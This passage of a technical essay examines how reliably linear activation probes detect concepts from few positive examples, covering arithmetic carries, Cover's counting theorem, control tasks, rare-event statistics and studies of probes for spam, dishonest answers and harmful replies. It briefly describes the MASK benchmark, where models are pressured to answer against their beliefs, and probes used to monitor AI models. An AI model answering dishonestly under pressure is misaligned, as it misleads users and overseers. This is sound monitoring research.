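As with a single column, a linear probe could compute the carry from separately stored digits, since Φ is a weighted sum of them. Slightly inaccurate weights would cause mistakes when Φ is near an integer, but not when it is far from one. Such a probe would therefore do well on ordinary carries and fail on long cascades.

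Decoding the last digit of the column's sum gives better evidence that the network computes something. The digit pairs (2, 2) and (7, 7) have sums ending in 4, while (2, 7) and (7, 2) have sums ending in 9. By the same argument as for columns that sum to nine, linear scores computed from separately stored digits must get at least one of these four pairs wrong. All 100 digit pairs can be divided into such groups of four, and adding a third digit doesn't change the argument, so the accuracy of such scores can't exceed 75% on uniformly random digits. The accuracy of 98.60% therefore means the activations contain the digits in some combined form. This is expected in the last layer, immediately before the model produces the answer digit. Small neural-network probes found hardly any information about the column's sum before layer 24 of 36.

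Another experiment suggests that the carry is decoded less reliably than the column sum. Wen and colleagues reconstructed answer digits from the decoded column sum and carry, and got the right digit 86.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they used the true carry with the decoded sum, but only to 90.5% when they used the true sum with the decoded carry.

They also tested whether the carry direction affects the output. They averaged the activations for answers of 4 with an incoming carry of 1, did the same for answers of 5 with an incoming carry of 2, and shifted activations along the line between the two averages. This switched the model's output digit between 4 and 5, and examples near the boundary needed a smaller shift. But the two averages differ in the answer digit as well as in the carry. In the last layer, a shift towards activations that produce a 5 should make a 5 more likely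 whatever the network does with carries.

Dalton's carry probes were much less accurate. Dalton tested them on an earlier version and the final version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and averaged the results over all 32 layers. At the end of the prompt, before any written reasoning, the probes identified the carry out of a column with 72% to 73% accuracy and the carry into a column with 71% to 74%. Always choosing the more common value would have given 55% and 57%, respectively. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, accuracy fell to between 57% and 61%. The probes for the answer digit scored 19% to 23%, below the 25% from always choosing the most common digit.

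A probe could predict carries with 72% accuracy even if the model hadn't computed them, since one of a column's two digits is enough to predict the carry with 75% accuracy on random problems.

The difference from Qwen3-4B could have several causes. Wen and colleagues had thousands of examples and probed just before the model produced the digit. Dalton had at most 192 training problems, and far fewer for the highest columns. Even 192 problems provide only about 19 examples of each answer digit from 0 to 9, compared with about 70 in the experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The answer-digit probes may therefore have failed for lack of examples, so their failure is poor evidence that the information was absent.

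Balancing examples by the number of carries adds few cascades, because even when every column of a sum produces a carry, most columns would do so without receiving one. Among the 55 digit pairs that produce a carry when they receive one, only 10 (18%) sum to nine and therefore need the incoming carry.

Dalton also tried to change the carry inside the model to see whether the answer would change to match. Shifting activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than shifting them along random directions. A second method learned which part of an activation to swap between two problems with opposite carries. It swapped about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but produced the expected answer in only 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the earlier version of the model and 12.5% for the final one. Copying the activations of eight consecutive tokens from one problem to the other never produced the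 expected answer. All of these tests used problems in which reversing the carry would alter only one digit of the answer, so they provide no evidence about cascades, where the change passes on to other columns.

### A digit in another base

In *The Shape of Addition* and the other studies of language models, researchers can't be sure which method the model uses. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small networks on a task with a short formula, so that they could check each step. The network receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and must output the digit at position D when N is written in base B. Positions count from 0 on the right. In base 16, for example, 255 has two digits, both equal to 15, so the answer is 15 for D = 0 and D = 1, and 0 for D = 2. The formula is

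y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. It suggests a calculation in stages: raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder.

They trained three ten-layer networks on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks answered 99.83% of questions correctly on average when tested on combinations of number and base that were absent from training.

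Linear regression probes seemed to confirm the staged calculation. They were scored by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that their predictions account for. At the token for D, the probes decoded B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N / B^D, whether or not it was rounded down, with an R² of 0.96. The final answer was easiest to decode in the last layer, at the position where the network produces its second output digit, with an R² of 0.94.

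Darade and Thorat tested whether these values could be predicted without the network. A regression directly on N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.25 for B^D, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the answer. However, probes on untrained networks decoded some intermediate quantities almost as well as probes on trained ones. For the quotient, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and 1.

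For B^D, part of the reason may be that the probing data contained few distinct values. With only ten bases and at most ten positions, B^D could take at most 100 values, while each activation had 384 numbers. Even random layers can mix B and D enough for a regression to learn a separate value for each combination. Cross-validation split the examples at random, so the same combinations would have appeared in both the training and test sets.

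An R² of 0.96 also leaves a typical error of a fifth of the quotient's standard deviation, while the next step of the formula requires the exact rounded quotient. The quotient is largest when D = 0, where it equals N, and these large values dominate the score, so a probe could be badly wrong about small quotients without lowering R² by much.

The next experiments tested whether the network used the decoded quantities. Attention moves information between token positions, and Darade and Thorat first blocked it from the position of D to the two positions that produce the answer. Blocking it in all ten layers, numbered 0 to 9, reduced accuracy to 32%. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Accuracy fell to 91% when the block also covered layers 2 and 3, and to 35% when it covered layer 1 as well. The answer therefore depended most on information moved in the early layers,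 but the quotient could already be decoded there, so this test didn't settle which information the network was using.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran each network on one problem but replaced the vectors that the output positions read from the position of D with those from another problem, the donor. If the output positions were reading the quotient there, a donor with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but the networks gave the original answer in 100% of cases. When the donor differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore received information from the position of D about which digit to report, but none about N or B that affected the answer.

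The quotient might still have reached the output by another path. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention links that was enough to answer most of the questions correctly. The sets they found kept about 20% of the candidate links, counted layer by layer, and answered 93.4% of the questions correctly. In these reduced networks, information about N, B and D travelled to the output positions along mostly separate routes.

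These experiments show that the output positions don't rely on the quotient that the probes decoded at the position of D. The model could still calculate the formula in stages at the output positions, because the researchers did not work out how those positions combine N, B and D. Darade and Thorat suggest that an unused quantity like this quotient could arise because a transformer applies the same weights at every token position. A transformation that is useful at the output may also run at the position of D, where its result isn't used.

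## Why can a probe fit a handful of positives perfectly and still be wrong?

Dalton's probes for the two highest columns had 17 training examples each, while each activation had 4,096 numbers. With so few examples in so many dimensions, a linear probe can classify its training set perfectly even if the labels are random.

### Fitting any labels at all

A linear probe has d weights and a bias, so training can adjust d + 1 numbers. Fitting n training examples exactly means solving n equations, w · x + b = y, where y is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution whatever the labels are.

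A linear probe cannot fit every labelling of a larger sample. For four points in the plane, a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two label one pair of opposite corners positive and the other pair negative. The four digit pairs used earlier to test for a column sum of nine have this pattern.

Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For n points in general position, the number of labellings that a linear classifier with a bias can fit is

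2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)],

where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Each labelling that already works can be extended to the new point in at least one way. It can be extended in two ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of these cases is the same count with d − 1 in place of d. Orhan's boundaries all pass through the origin, and a bias is equivalent to one extra dimension.

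Dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the share of all labellings that the probe can fit, which equals the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 coin tosses. The share is exactly one half when n = 2(d + 1), and it falls quickly as n passes that point. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit 98.5% of the labellings of 8,000 points but only 1.2% of the labellings of 8,400.

Unbalanced labels are easier to fit. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated the threshold for perfect separation of normally distributed data. If random labels are 90% one class and 10% the other, separation remains likely up to about 3.9 examples per dimension, compared with two for balanced labels. At a base rate of 1%, their formula gives about 19 examples per dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly 78,000 examples, so a probe could perfectly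 separate some 780 randomly chosen "positives" from the rest.

When the labels do depend on the activations, separation can persist in even larger samples. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) explains that a strong signal and a high dimension both contribute to it. Perfect training accuracy is therefore uninformative when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and weak evidence when there are somewhat more.

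Separable data also cause a problem for logistic regression. Once w and b separate the classes, multiplying both by any number above 1 reduces the loss, so the weights grow without limit unless a penalty stops them. The strength of that penalty can greatly affect test accuracy. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on six language models and six datasets and found that the activations were often nearly separable. Yet on one dataset, Common, logistic probes with a fixed penalty reached test accuracies of only 65% to 70% at the best layer. Choosing the penalty on held-out data raised this to between 72% and 75%. A plain difference of means also beat the fixed penalty on this dataset in all six models, although it did slightly worse on average over the six datasets.

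### Random labels as a check

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training each probe a second time on a control task, in which the labels are random. For probes that identify parts of speech, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

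| Probe on ELMo, an early language model | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe is much better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. Hewitt and Liang give each word a random label but keep it the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well on new text by recognising words. If each occurrence had its own random label, a probe with fewer examples than dimensions would still fit the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy would be no better than chance.

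Hewitt and Liang's control task is less informative when training examples are scarce. A probe can learn a word's random label only if the word occurs in the training set, so after training on a dozen examples, its control accuracy on new text is bound to be low. Its selectivity may then look good only because the sample was small.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) compares description lengths instead of accuracies. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe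 the probe. A probe that has memorised its labels saves little, because describing it takes about as many bits as listing the labels.

A control for a rare concept should keep the base rate and be scored with a metric such as AUC. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does both. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

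A researcher could adapt this control to carries by shuffling the labels only among problems with the same upper digit. The control probe could still learn that a 9 usually produces a carry and a 1 rarely does. Any advantage the real probe had over the control would have to come from something other than the upper digit.

One shuffle isn't enough if the test set is small. With ten positives and ten negatives, a probe that has learned nothing reaches an AUC of 0.73 or more just under 5% of the time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated its shuffle ten times with three versions of each network. On a parity task with a baseline of 50%, average control accuracies stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

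### How far the direction can be from the truth

The difference-of-means probe is simple enough that we can calculate its error. Suppose each activation is its class mean plus independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. Let Δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ be the true difference between the class means, and let s be its length, which is the distance between the class means in standard deviations of the noise.

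With unlimited negatives, the researcher knows μ⁻ exactly. The average of n positives, however, misses μ⁺ by an error e, which has variance 1/n in each dimension and therefore a squared length of about d/n. In a high-dimensional space, a random vector such as e is almost perpendicular to Δ. By Pythagoras, the probe's direction w = Δ + e has a squared length of about s² + d/n, of which only s² comes from the true direction. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, then

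cos²θ ≈ s² / (s² + d/n) = 1 / (1 + d/(n s²)).

Along w, new positives score s cos θ higher than negatives on average, and each score has noise of standard deviation 1. The difference between a random positive and a random negative therefore has a standard deviation of √2, which gives AUC = Φ(s cos θ / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The results for d = 4,096 and s = 4 are as follows:

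| Positives | Angle from true direction | AUC | Recall with threshold at midpoint | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79° | 0.71 | 0% | 6% |
| 100 | 58° | 0.93 | 5% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 27° | 0.99 | 91% | 89% |
| unlimited | 0° | 0.998 | 98% | 95% |

The first row shows a zero despite an AUC of 0.71 because the threshold is too high. The ten training positives score about 20.6 standard deviations above the average negative, because w contains part of each one's noise. A new positive shares none of that noise and scores only 0.8 standard deviations above the average negative. A threshold halfway between the training averages, at 10.3, therefore classifies every training positive correctly but misses almost every new one. Choosing the threshold from held-out scores corrects its position but can't improve the direction.

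The angle falls to 45° when n = d/s², which is 256 positives here. With classes half as far apart (s = 2), reaching 45° would take 1,024 positives.

Negatives also add error. With N of them, d/n becomes d(1/n + 1/N), and with ten positives and ten negatives the AUC drops from 0.71 to 0.65. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this error for several kinds of linear probe. They held the positives fixed, drew the negatives at random, and proved that the variance of the resulting direction falls in proportion to 1/N. Adding negatives therefore makes the direction more stable but doesn't remove the error from the positives.

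This can make a bad probe look reliable. If a researcher trains the probe above twice, with the same ten positives but a new sample of 1,000 negatives each time, the two directions will have a cosine of about 0.99 with each other and only 0.19 with the true direction. Repeating the experiment with new positives would expose the problem, but a researcher with only ten positives can't do that.

Dropping examples at random is a partial substitute. Gao and colleagues repeatedly discarded 20% of their training data and compared the directions of the resulting probes. The median cosine, averaged over layers, was 0.90 for logistic probes with a tuned penalty and 0.81 for those with a fixed one. But two such subsamples share about 80% of their examples, so even difference-of-means directions computed from meaningless labels would have a cosine of about 0.8.

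Logistic regression depends similarly on the average of the positives. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022) builds on Owen's 2007 result that, as the number of negatives grows without limit and the positives stay fixed, the logistic weights come to depend on the positives only through their mean. With equal, independent normal noise, the limiting direction is the difference of means, so the table applies to logistic regression in this limit too. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) proves that a wider class of linear classifiers has the same limit as logistic regression.

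In practice, a probe with few positives may be far from this limit. The theorem requires negatives on every side of the positives' mean, and Goldman and Zhang show that the number needed grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the class means. If that distance is three standard deviations in one dimension, their variance formula implies that a standard error of 0.1 requires about eight million negatives. In the example with ten positives, the distance is 20.6, so any real sample would be separable and the penalty would determine the weights. A very strong penalty brings the direction back to the difference of means.

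Probes can do much better on real activations than in the table, because the activations' variation is usually concentrated in far fewer than d dimensions. If the noise occupied only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, with the same strength in each, d/n would become 100/n and ten positives would give an AUC of 0.99. This may be why Tyagi and Heimersheim found probes reliable with a handful of positives. The concentration helps less if a few very noisy dimensions dominate, because the average of ten positives may be far off in those dimensions. A researcher can reduce their influence by estimating the noise's covariance matrix from the plentiful negatives and multiplying w by its inverse, as Marks and Tegmark did.

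### A sample-size bound with a counting error

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to calculate how many training examples a probe needs without assuming anything about the noise. They used a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the probe that best fits the training data can be than the best probe of its kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference in accuracy is at most

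√(2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n),

where |F| is the number of different probes that training could produce. Their example is a logistic probe with D = 4,096, n = 65,536 and δ = 10⁻⁸. If the computer stores each of the D + 1 weights in 32 bits, each weight can take 2³² values. They conclude that |F| = 2³² × (D + 1).

That count is wrong, because every value of one weight can occur with every value of the others. Two weights allow 2³² × 2³² combinations, and D + 1 weights allow (2³²)^(D + 1). The correction changes the result completely:

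| | Published count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| Number of probes, \|F\| | 2³² × 4,097 | (2³²)^4,097 |
| ln(2\|F\|/δ) | 49.6 | 90,893 |
| Bound with 65,536 examples | 0.039 | 1.67 |
| Examples needed for a bound of 0.05 | about 40,000 | about 73 million |

Two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.67 rules nothing out. The error also affects the sample sizes recommended elsewhere in the paper. Correcting it raises one recommendation, for comparing the language model BERT with a deliberately damaged copy, from 22,263 training examples to nearly eight million.

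Storing the weights less precisely doesn't fix the method. Even if each weight could take only two values, a bound of 0.05 would require 2.3 million examples. The required sample grows in proportion to the number of weights because the logarithm of the correct count does. Under the published count, the required sample barely depends on d.

A probe doesn't necessarily need 73 million examples, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of activations, including ones far less favourable than a real network's. Zhu and colleagues also simulated how often a test would detect a real difference between two probes, and those results don't depend on the bound. On the task of distinguishing past from present tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to compare BERT reliably with GloVe, an older method of representing words, but 4,096 were enough.

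For a rare concept, even a valid bound of 0.05 on accuracy would be of little use, because a probe that always predicts "absent" already has an error rate below 0.05.

### Small test sets and low base rates

Held-out examples show whether a probe has just memorised its training set, but a handful of positives gives only a rough estimate of recall. Suppose a probe detects all ten positives in a test set. If its true recall is R, the probability of this result is R¹⁰, which is 5% when R = 0.74. The test therefore supports only the claim that recall is above about 74%, at 95% confidence. A single miss lowers this limit to 61%. To support a recall above 90%, the probe would have to detect all the positives in a set of 29, and for 99%, all the positives in a set of 299.

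The same shortage makes it hard to choose a threshold that misses almost nothing. If a researcher sets the threshold at the lowest score among ten held-out positives, the next positive has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below it. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) argues that existing methods can't guarantee a miss rate below about 1/N from N positives without stronger assumptions. The paper's method sets a lower threshold by extrapolating from the lowest positive scores. This requires assumptions about how quickly the probability of even lower scores falls, and ten positives are far too few to check them.

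False alarms are easier to measure because negatives are plentiful, but their rate has to be extremely low. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probe described earlier, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, has a precision of about 0.9%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) discusses the same effect in predicting cardiac arrests.

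For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 33,000 negatives with no false alarms. A random sample of that size also contains about three positives. Unless the researcher finds and relabels them, the probe's correct detections will count as false alarms.

At this base rate, even the exact direction from the earlier example, with its AUC of 0.998, has a precision of only 2.7% at 90% recall. Raising the threshold until half of the flagged examples are true positives lowers recall to about 55%.

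## How few positive examples suffice in practice?

For an easy concept such as spam, a handful of positive examples can be enough to train a useful probe, especially with many negatives. Concepts that can't be identified from single words have needed anywhere from dozens to thousands of labelled examples.

### Spam and dishonesty

Tyagi and Heimersheim first presented their experiments at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, under the title *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. The 2026 version has a bolder title but almost the same abstract.

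For the spam task, they probed layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b on emails from the Enron-Spam dataset. For dishonesty, they probed layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the MASK benchmark, which uses neutral questions to establish what the model believes and then prompts that pressure it to answer differently. One such prompt might mention a boss who insists on the wrong completion date for the Eiffel Tower.

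They compared thirteen probes from four families. Three families had four probes each, one for each way of pooling tokens: ordinary linear probes, linear probes on 1,024 features from a sparse autoencoder, and cosine-similarity probes, which need no fitting because they compare an activation with the average positive and the average negative. The fourth family was a single attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

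Tyagi and Heimersheim trained the probes on up to 150 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed set of them (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table gives the average effect of the large set on the five probes with the highest AUC.

| Test data | Positives | Change in AUC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
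| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives help the probe estimate the negative class more accurately, but a balanced set with 50 or more examples of each class already provides much of that accuracy. At that size, adding negatives therefore produces almost no gain in AUC, although it improved recall on dishonest answers as much with 50 to 150 positives as with 1 to 10. On the text messages, which tested whether probes trained on emails would work on another kind of spam, the extra negatives reduced recall.

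These averages may overstate how well the method works. Tyagi and Heimersheim set no validation data aside for their main results, so they seem to have ranked the probes by test score to pick the five best. A developer with only three positive examples could not rank probes this way.

### What the spam result leaves out

Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that success on spam does not guarantee success on complex misbehaviour. Their test sets are also balanced, so the results do not show how many alarms would be false at a realistic base rate.

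They also filtered the data to avoid blaming a probe for the model's own mistakes. They asked Gemma whether each email was spam, then kept spam only if the model leaned towards "yes" and legitimate emails only if it leaned towards "no". The model's answer therefore classifies every remaining email correctly, so no probe could do better than asking the model. For dishonesty, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the pressure began.

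The filter makes sense for studying a model that can give the correct answer but withholds it. However, the results do not cover cases that are difficult for the model. An equivalent filter in arithmetic would keep only the sums a model gets right, so it would tend to discard long cascades, where Qwen3-4B made most of its off-by-one errors.

### When single words don't give the label away

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that on some public safety datasets, probes were already close to their best AUC with 32 labels. They explain that the words alone often reveal the label. To make the task harder, they built six datasets of minimal pairs, in which the positive and the negative share all their text except the part that decides the label. For example, one pair contains a true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and a false version in which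 only the name of the service is different.

With 32 labels, half of them positive, probes on these true and false statements performed near chance on every model in the Qwen2.5 family. Wu and Wei's main probe, which reads every layer at every token, needed 8,200 labels on the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to get halfway from chance to the best AUC it could reach. On the largest model (72 billion parameters), it needed 240 labels, 120 of them positive, to get halfway, which is a mediocre AUC of about 0.72.

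The number of labels needed fell roughly with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large needed about half as many. Tyagi and Heimersheim probed layers 15 to 24 of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for spam and saw a similar but less regular trend. Larger models tended to need fewer positives, most clearly in the range from 1 to 10. On text messages, however, the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the 4-billion-parameter model.

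Variety within a concept also matters. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models, half of them positive. The three concepts were high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. For the first two, half of the improvement typically came within 22 conversations, and 80 were nearly enough on Gemma-3-27B-IT. Instruction following typically took 164 conversations to reach half of its improvement.

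Checkervarty traced most of this difference to how well examples of one kind prepare a probe for other kinds. Given examples of the right kind, probes learned all three concepts about equally fast, getting halfway with 7 to 17 conversations. But failures to follow an instruction include needless refusals, biased answers, and answers that ignore a newly supplied document, and examples of one kind helped little with the others. For high-stakes situations, examples of one kind were enough to prepare a probe for nearly all the rest.

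A researcher can estimate this in advance by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. If T is the resulting AUC and K the number of kinds, Checkervarty's rule multiplies the number needed for one kind by

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

For a mixture of four kinds, R is 1.12 when T = 0.98, so the mixture needs only about 12% more examples than one kind alone. When T is at chance (0.5), R is 4 and each kind needs its own full set. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value in 12 of 14 tests on real conversations.

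These small numbers depend on extra labelled data. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking each probe on a separate set of 290 to 1,908 real conversations, which a researcher with ten positives would not have.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes trained on 90 labelled examples reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 across six models, and training on all 900 examples raised the range to 0.89 to 0.96. Ninety labels can be enough to rank examples usefully, even if they are not enough to detect rare events reliably.

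### Synthetic positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim expanded a small set of positive examples by asking GPT-4o-mini to write more spam. They showed it the real examples and everything it had written so far, and asked for up to five new emails at a time. A program rejected batches with exact duplicates, but some accepted emails were still very similar to one another.

Doubling the number of positives in this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average for the five best probes. Collecting twice as many real positives would have helped about as much. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that twofold expansion worked best for these five probes, while threefold worked best on average across all thirteen.

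Results worsened when the positives were expanded tenfold or twentyfold with synthetic examples, especially when there were few real ones. At twentyfold, 95% of the positives were synthetic, and the cosine-similarity probes, which rely directly on the average positive example, did much worse. Probes on SAE features, however, kept improving.

GPT-4o-mini wrote only positive examples, which is likely a problem. If most of the spam comes from one language model and all the legitimate emails come from people, a probe can score well in training by recognising the language model's style. Having the same model write negatives too, as Checkervarty did, removes this shortcut.

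Synthetic examples can still be unrepresentative, however. In Checkervarty's experiments, probes trained on real conversations of the same kind as the test data reached AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on synthetic ones levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. More text from the same prompt did not close the gap, but prompts that a language model wrote after seeing real examples raised the AUC by up to 0.23.

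### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed a promising remedy for scarce positive examples because they learn from unlabelled activations, which are plentiful. If one SAE feature already corresponds to the concept, training the probe only requires finding that feature, instead of estimating thousands of weights.

The SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for Gemma-2-9b has 16,384 features, of which about 408, or 2.5%, are active at a time. If every feature were active equally often and independently of the others, about ten irrelevant features would be active on both of two positive examples by chance. With three positive examples, the expected number falls to 0.25, so three would nearly single out the right feature.

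In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether this advantage appears in practice. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects from grammar to the occupations of famous people, and probed Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. One set of experiments varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, and another varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%.

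Their comparison simulates a researcher's choice of probing method. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation AUC from five standard ones, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and recorded its test AUC. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the candidates. On average, adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve test AUC at any sample size or class ratio. They found the same result on Llama-3.1-8B.

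Validation scores did little to distinguish methods on very small samples, because most methods tied at a perfect AUC. With four to twelve training examples, for instance, each validation fold held only two examples. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so the selection procedure mostly chose an SAE probe at the smallest sizes. The results at those sizes are therefore close to a direct comparison of SAE probes with the other methods, and SAE probes still had no advantage.

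The class-ratio experiments are less extreme than the spam experiments. Five per cent of 1,024 examples is 51 positives, while ten spam emails among 1,750 legitimate ones make up less than 0.6% of the total.

The simple calculation above may be too optimistic because real features are not independent. Three spam emails can share many features besides being spam, such as a sales pitch or a particular layout. Some concepts also have no single feature that represents them. An SAE probe needed several features to recognise politicians among historical figures, and cutting them from eight to one made it perform worse on altered names.

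Two months later, Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about SAE probes in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews, always with balanced training data. Their SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, rather than only its value at the last token. These probes beat ordinary last-token probes on most tasks, but did worse on sentiment when there were few examples.

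Much of the disagreement may come from pooling. In a separate test on 60 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when they used the last token, but 19.6% when they used the highest value over all tokens. Their win rate fell to 8.7% once the competing methods included an attention probe, which also uses all tokens. Tillman and Mossing did not compare against an attention probe.

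Their most data-efficient method added a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained the probe on the activation at the end of this longer prompt, without using an SAE. This works well for monitoring, but it changes what the probe measures. A model asked whether an addition contains a long cascade may work that out to answer, even if it does not compute this when it adds.

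### What each remedy can supply

| Remedy | Can supply | Cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Class weighting | a fit that doesn't neglect the few positives | information about positives outside the sample |
| Extra negatives | an accurate picture of normal activations, and of the false-alarm rate | the average or the variety of the positives |
| Synthetic positives | new wording, and kinds of example that the researcher can describe | kinds that nobody has thought of, or the true mix of cases |
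| Fewer input features | fewer weights to estimate | the concept, if the remaining features omit it |

Class weighting multiplies each positive example's contribution to the training loss. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, the usual setting gives each positive as much weight as 350 negatives, which is equivalent to copying it 350 times. This keeps the probe from lowering its loss by classifying everything as negative, but it adds no new information about the concept. When the data are linearly separable and the regularization penalty is weak, weighting also hardly changes the probe's direction, because the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin regardless of the weights.

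Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the classes for their linear and SAE probes. They say this worked better than sampling the positives more often, but give no figures. Their results come from using extra negatives and weighting together, so we can't tell how much either contributes alone.

Giving a probe fewer inputs can help when labels are scarce. On Qwen2.5-32B, Wu and Wei's simpler probe, which reads one token at one layer, beat their probe that reads everything when there were fewer than about 9,100 labels. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each example by its angular distances to 300 or 600 reference examples instead of the 2,048 to 4,096 numbers in an activation. Probes trained on these distances were about as accurate as ordinary probes, but both had hundreds of training examples. With ten positives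 and ten negatives, a probe with even 300 inputs can fit any assignment of labels.

The choice of inputs to the probe matters more when the concept is rare. Selecting the features that differ most between the classes relies on the same few positives, so it also picks up their chance differences. Keeping the directions along which unlabelled activations vary most avoids this, but it can discard the concept. A concept with base rate π whose classes lie s standard deviations apart adds π(1 − π)s² to the variance along its direction. For a cascade through three columns, with π = 0.00045 and s = 4, this adds only 0.007 to a noise variance of 1.

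### No test on arithmetic

None of these studies tested a narrow joint arithmetic condition, such as a carry that passes through three columns. Kantamneni and colleagues list only one arithmetic dataset among their 113, and it appears to be a multiple-choice task with no labels for carries.

Another 21 of their datasets cover two-word phrases such as "living room" and "credit card". Each phrase is a joint condition on two tokens, but an easy one to detect. Ordinary logistic probes had an AUC of at least 0.998 on all seven of the phrases included in the 60-task test. Such phrases appear many times in a language model's training data, and the model may treat each as a unit. It is unlikely to do the same for one particular pattern of digits.

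Wu and Wei's policy dataset is closer in structure. It pairs the same content with one rule that the content breaks and another that it doesn't, so the content alone does not determine the label. But half of the examples are positive, and the condition is broad.

Arithmetic would suit the missing experiment because a researcher could train a probe on ten cascades and still generate thousands of others, along with near misses, to test it. The results on spam are a poor guide to how well such a probe would work. Training on cascades of one length might help little with other lengths, as happened with Checkervarty's different kinds of instruction failure. Ten positives spread over three lengths would then provide only about three useful examples for each length, whereas Checkervarty's probes needed roughly four to nine positives of a kind to make half of their improvement.

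## Does a network represent a concept it seldom met in training?

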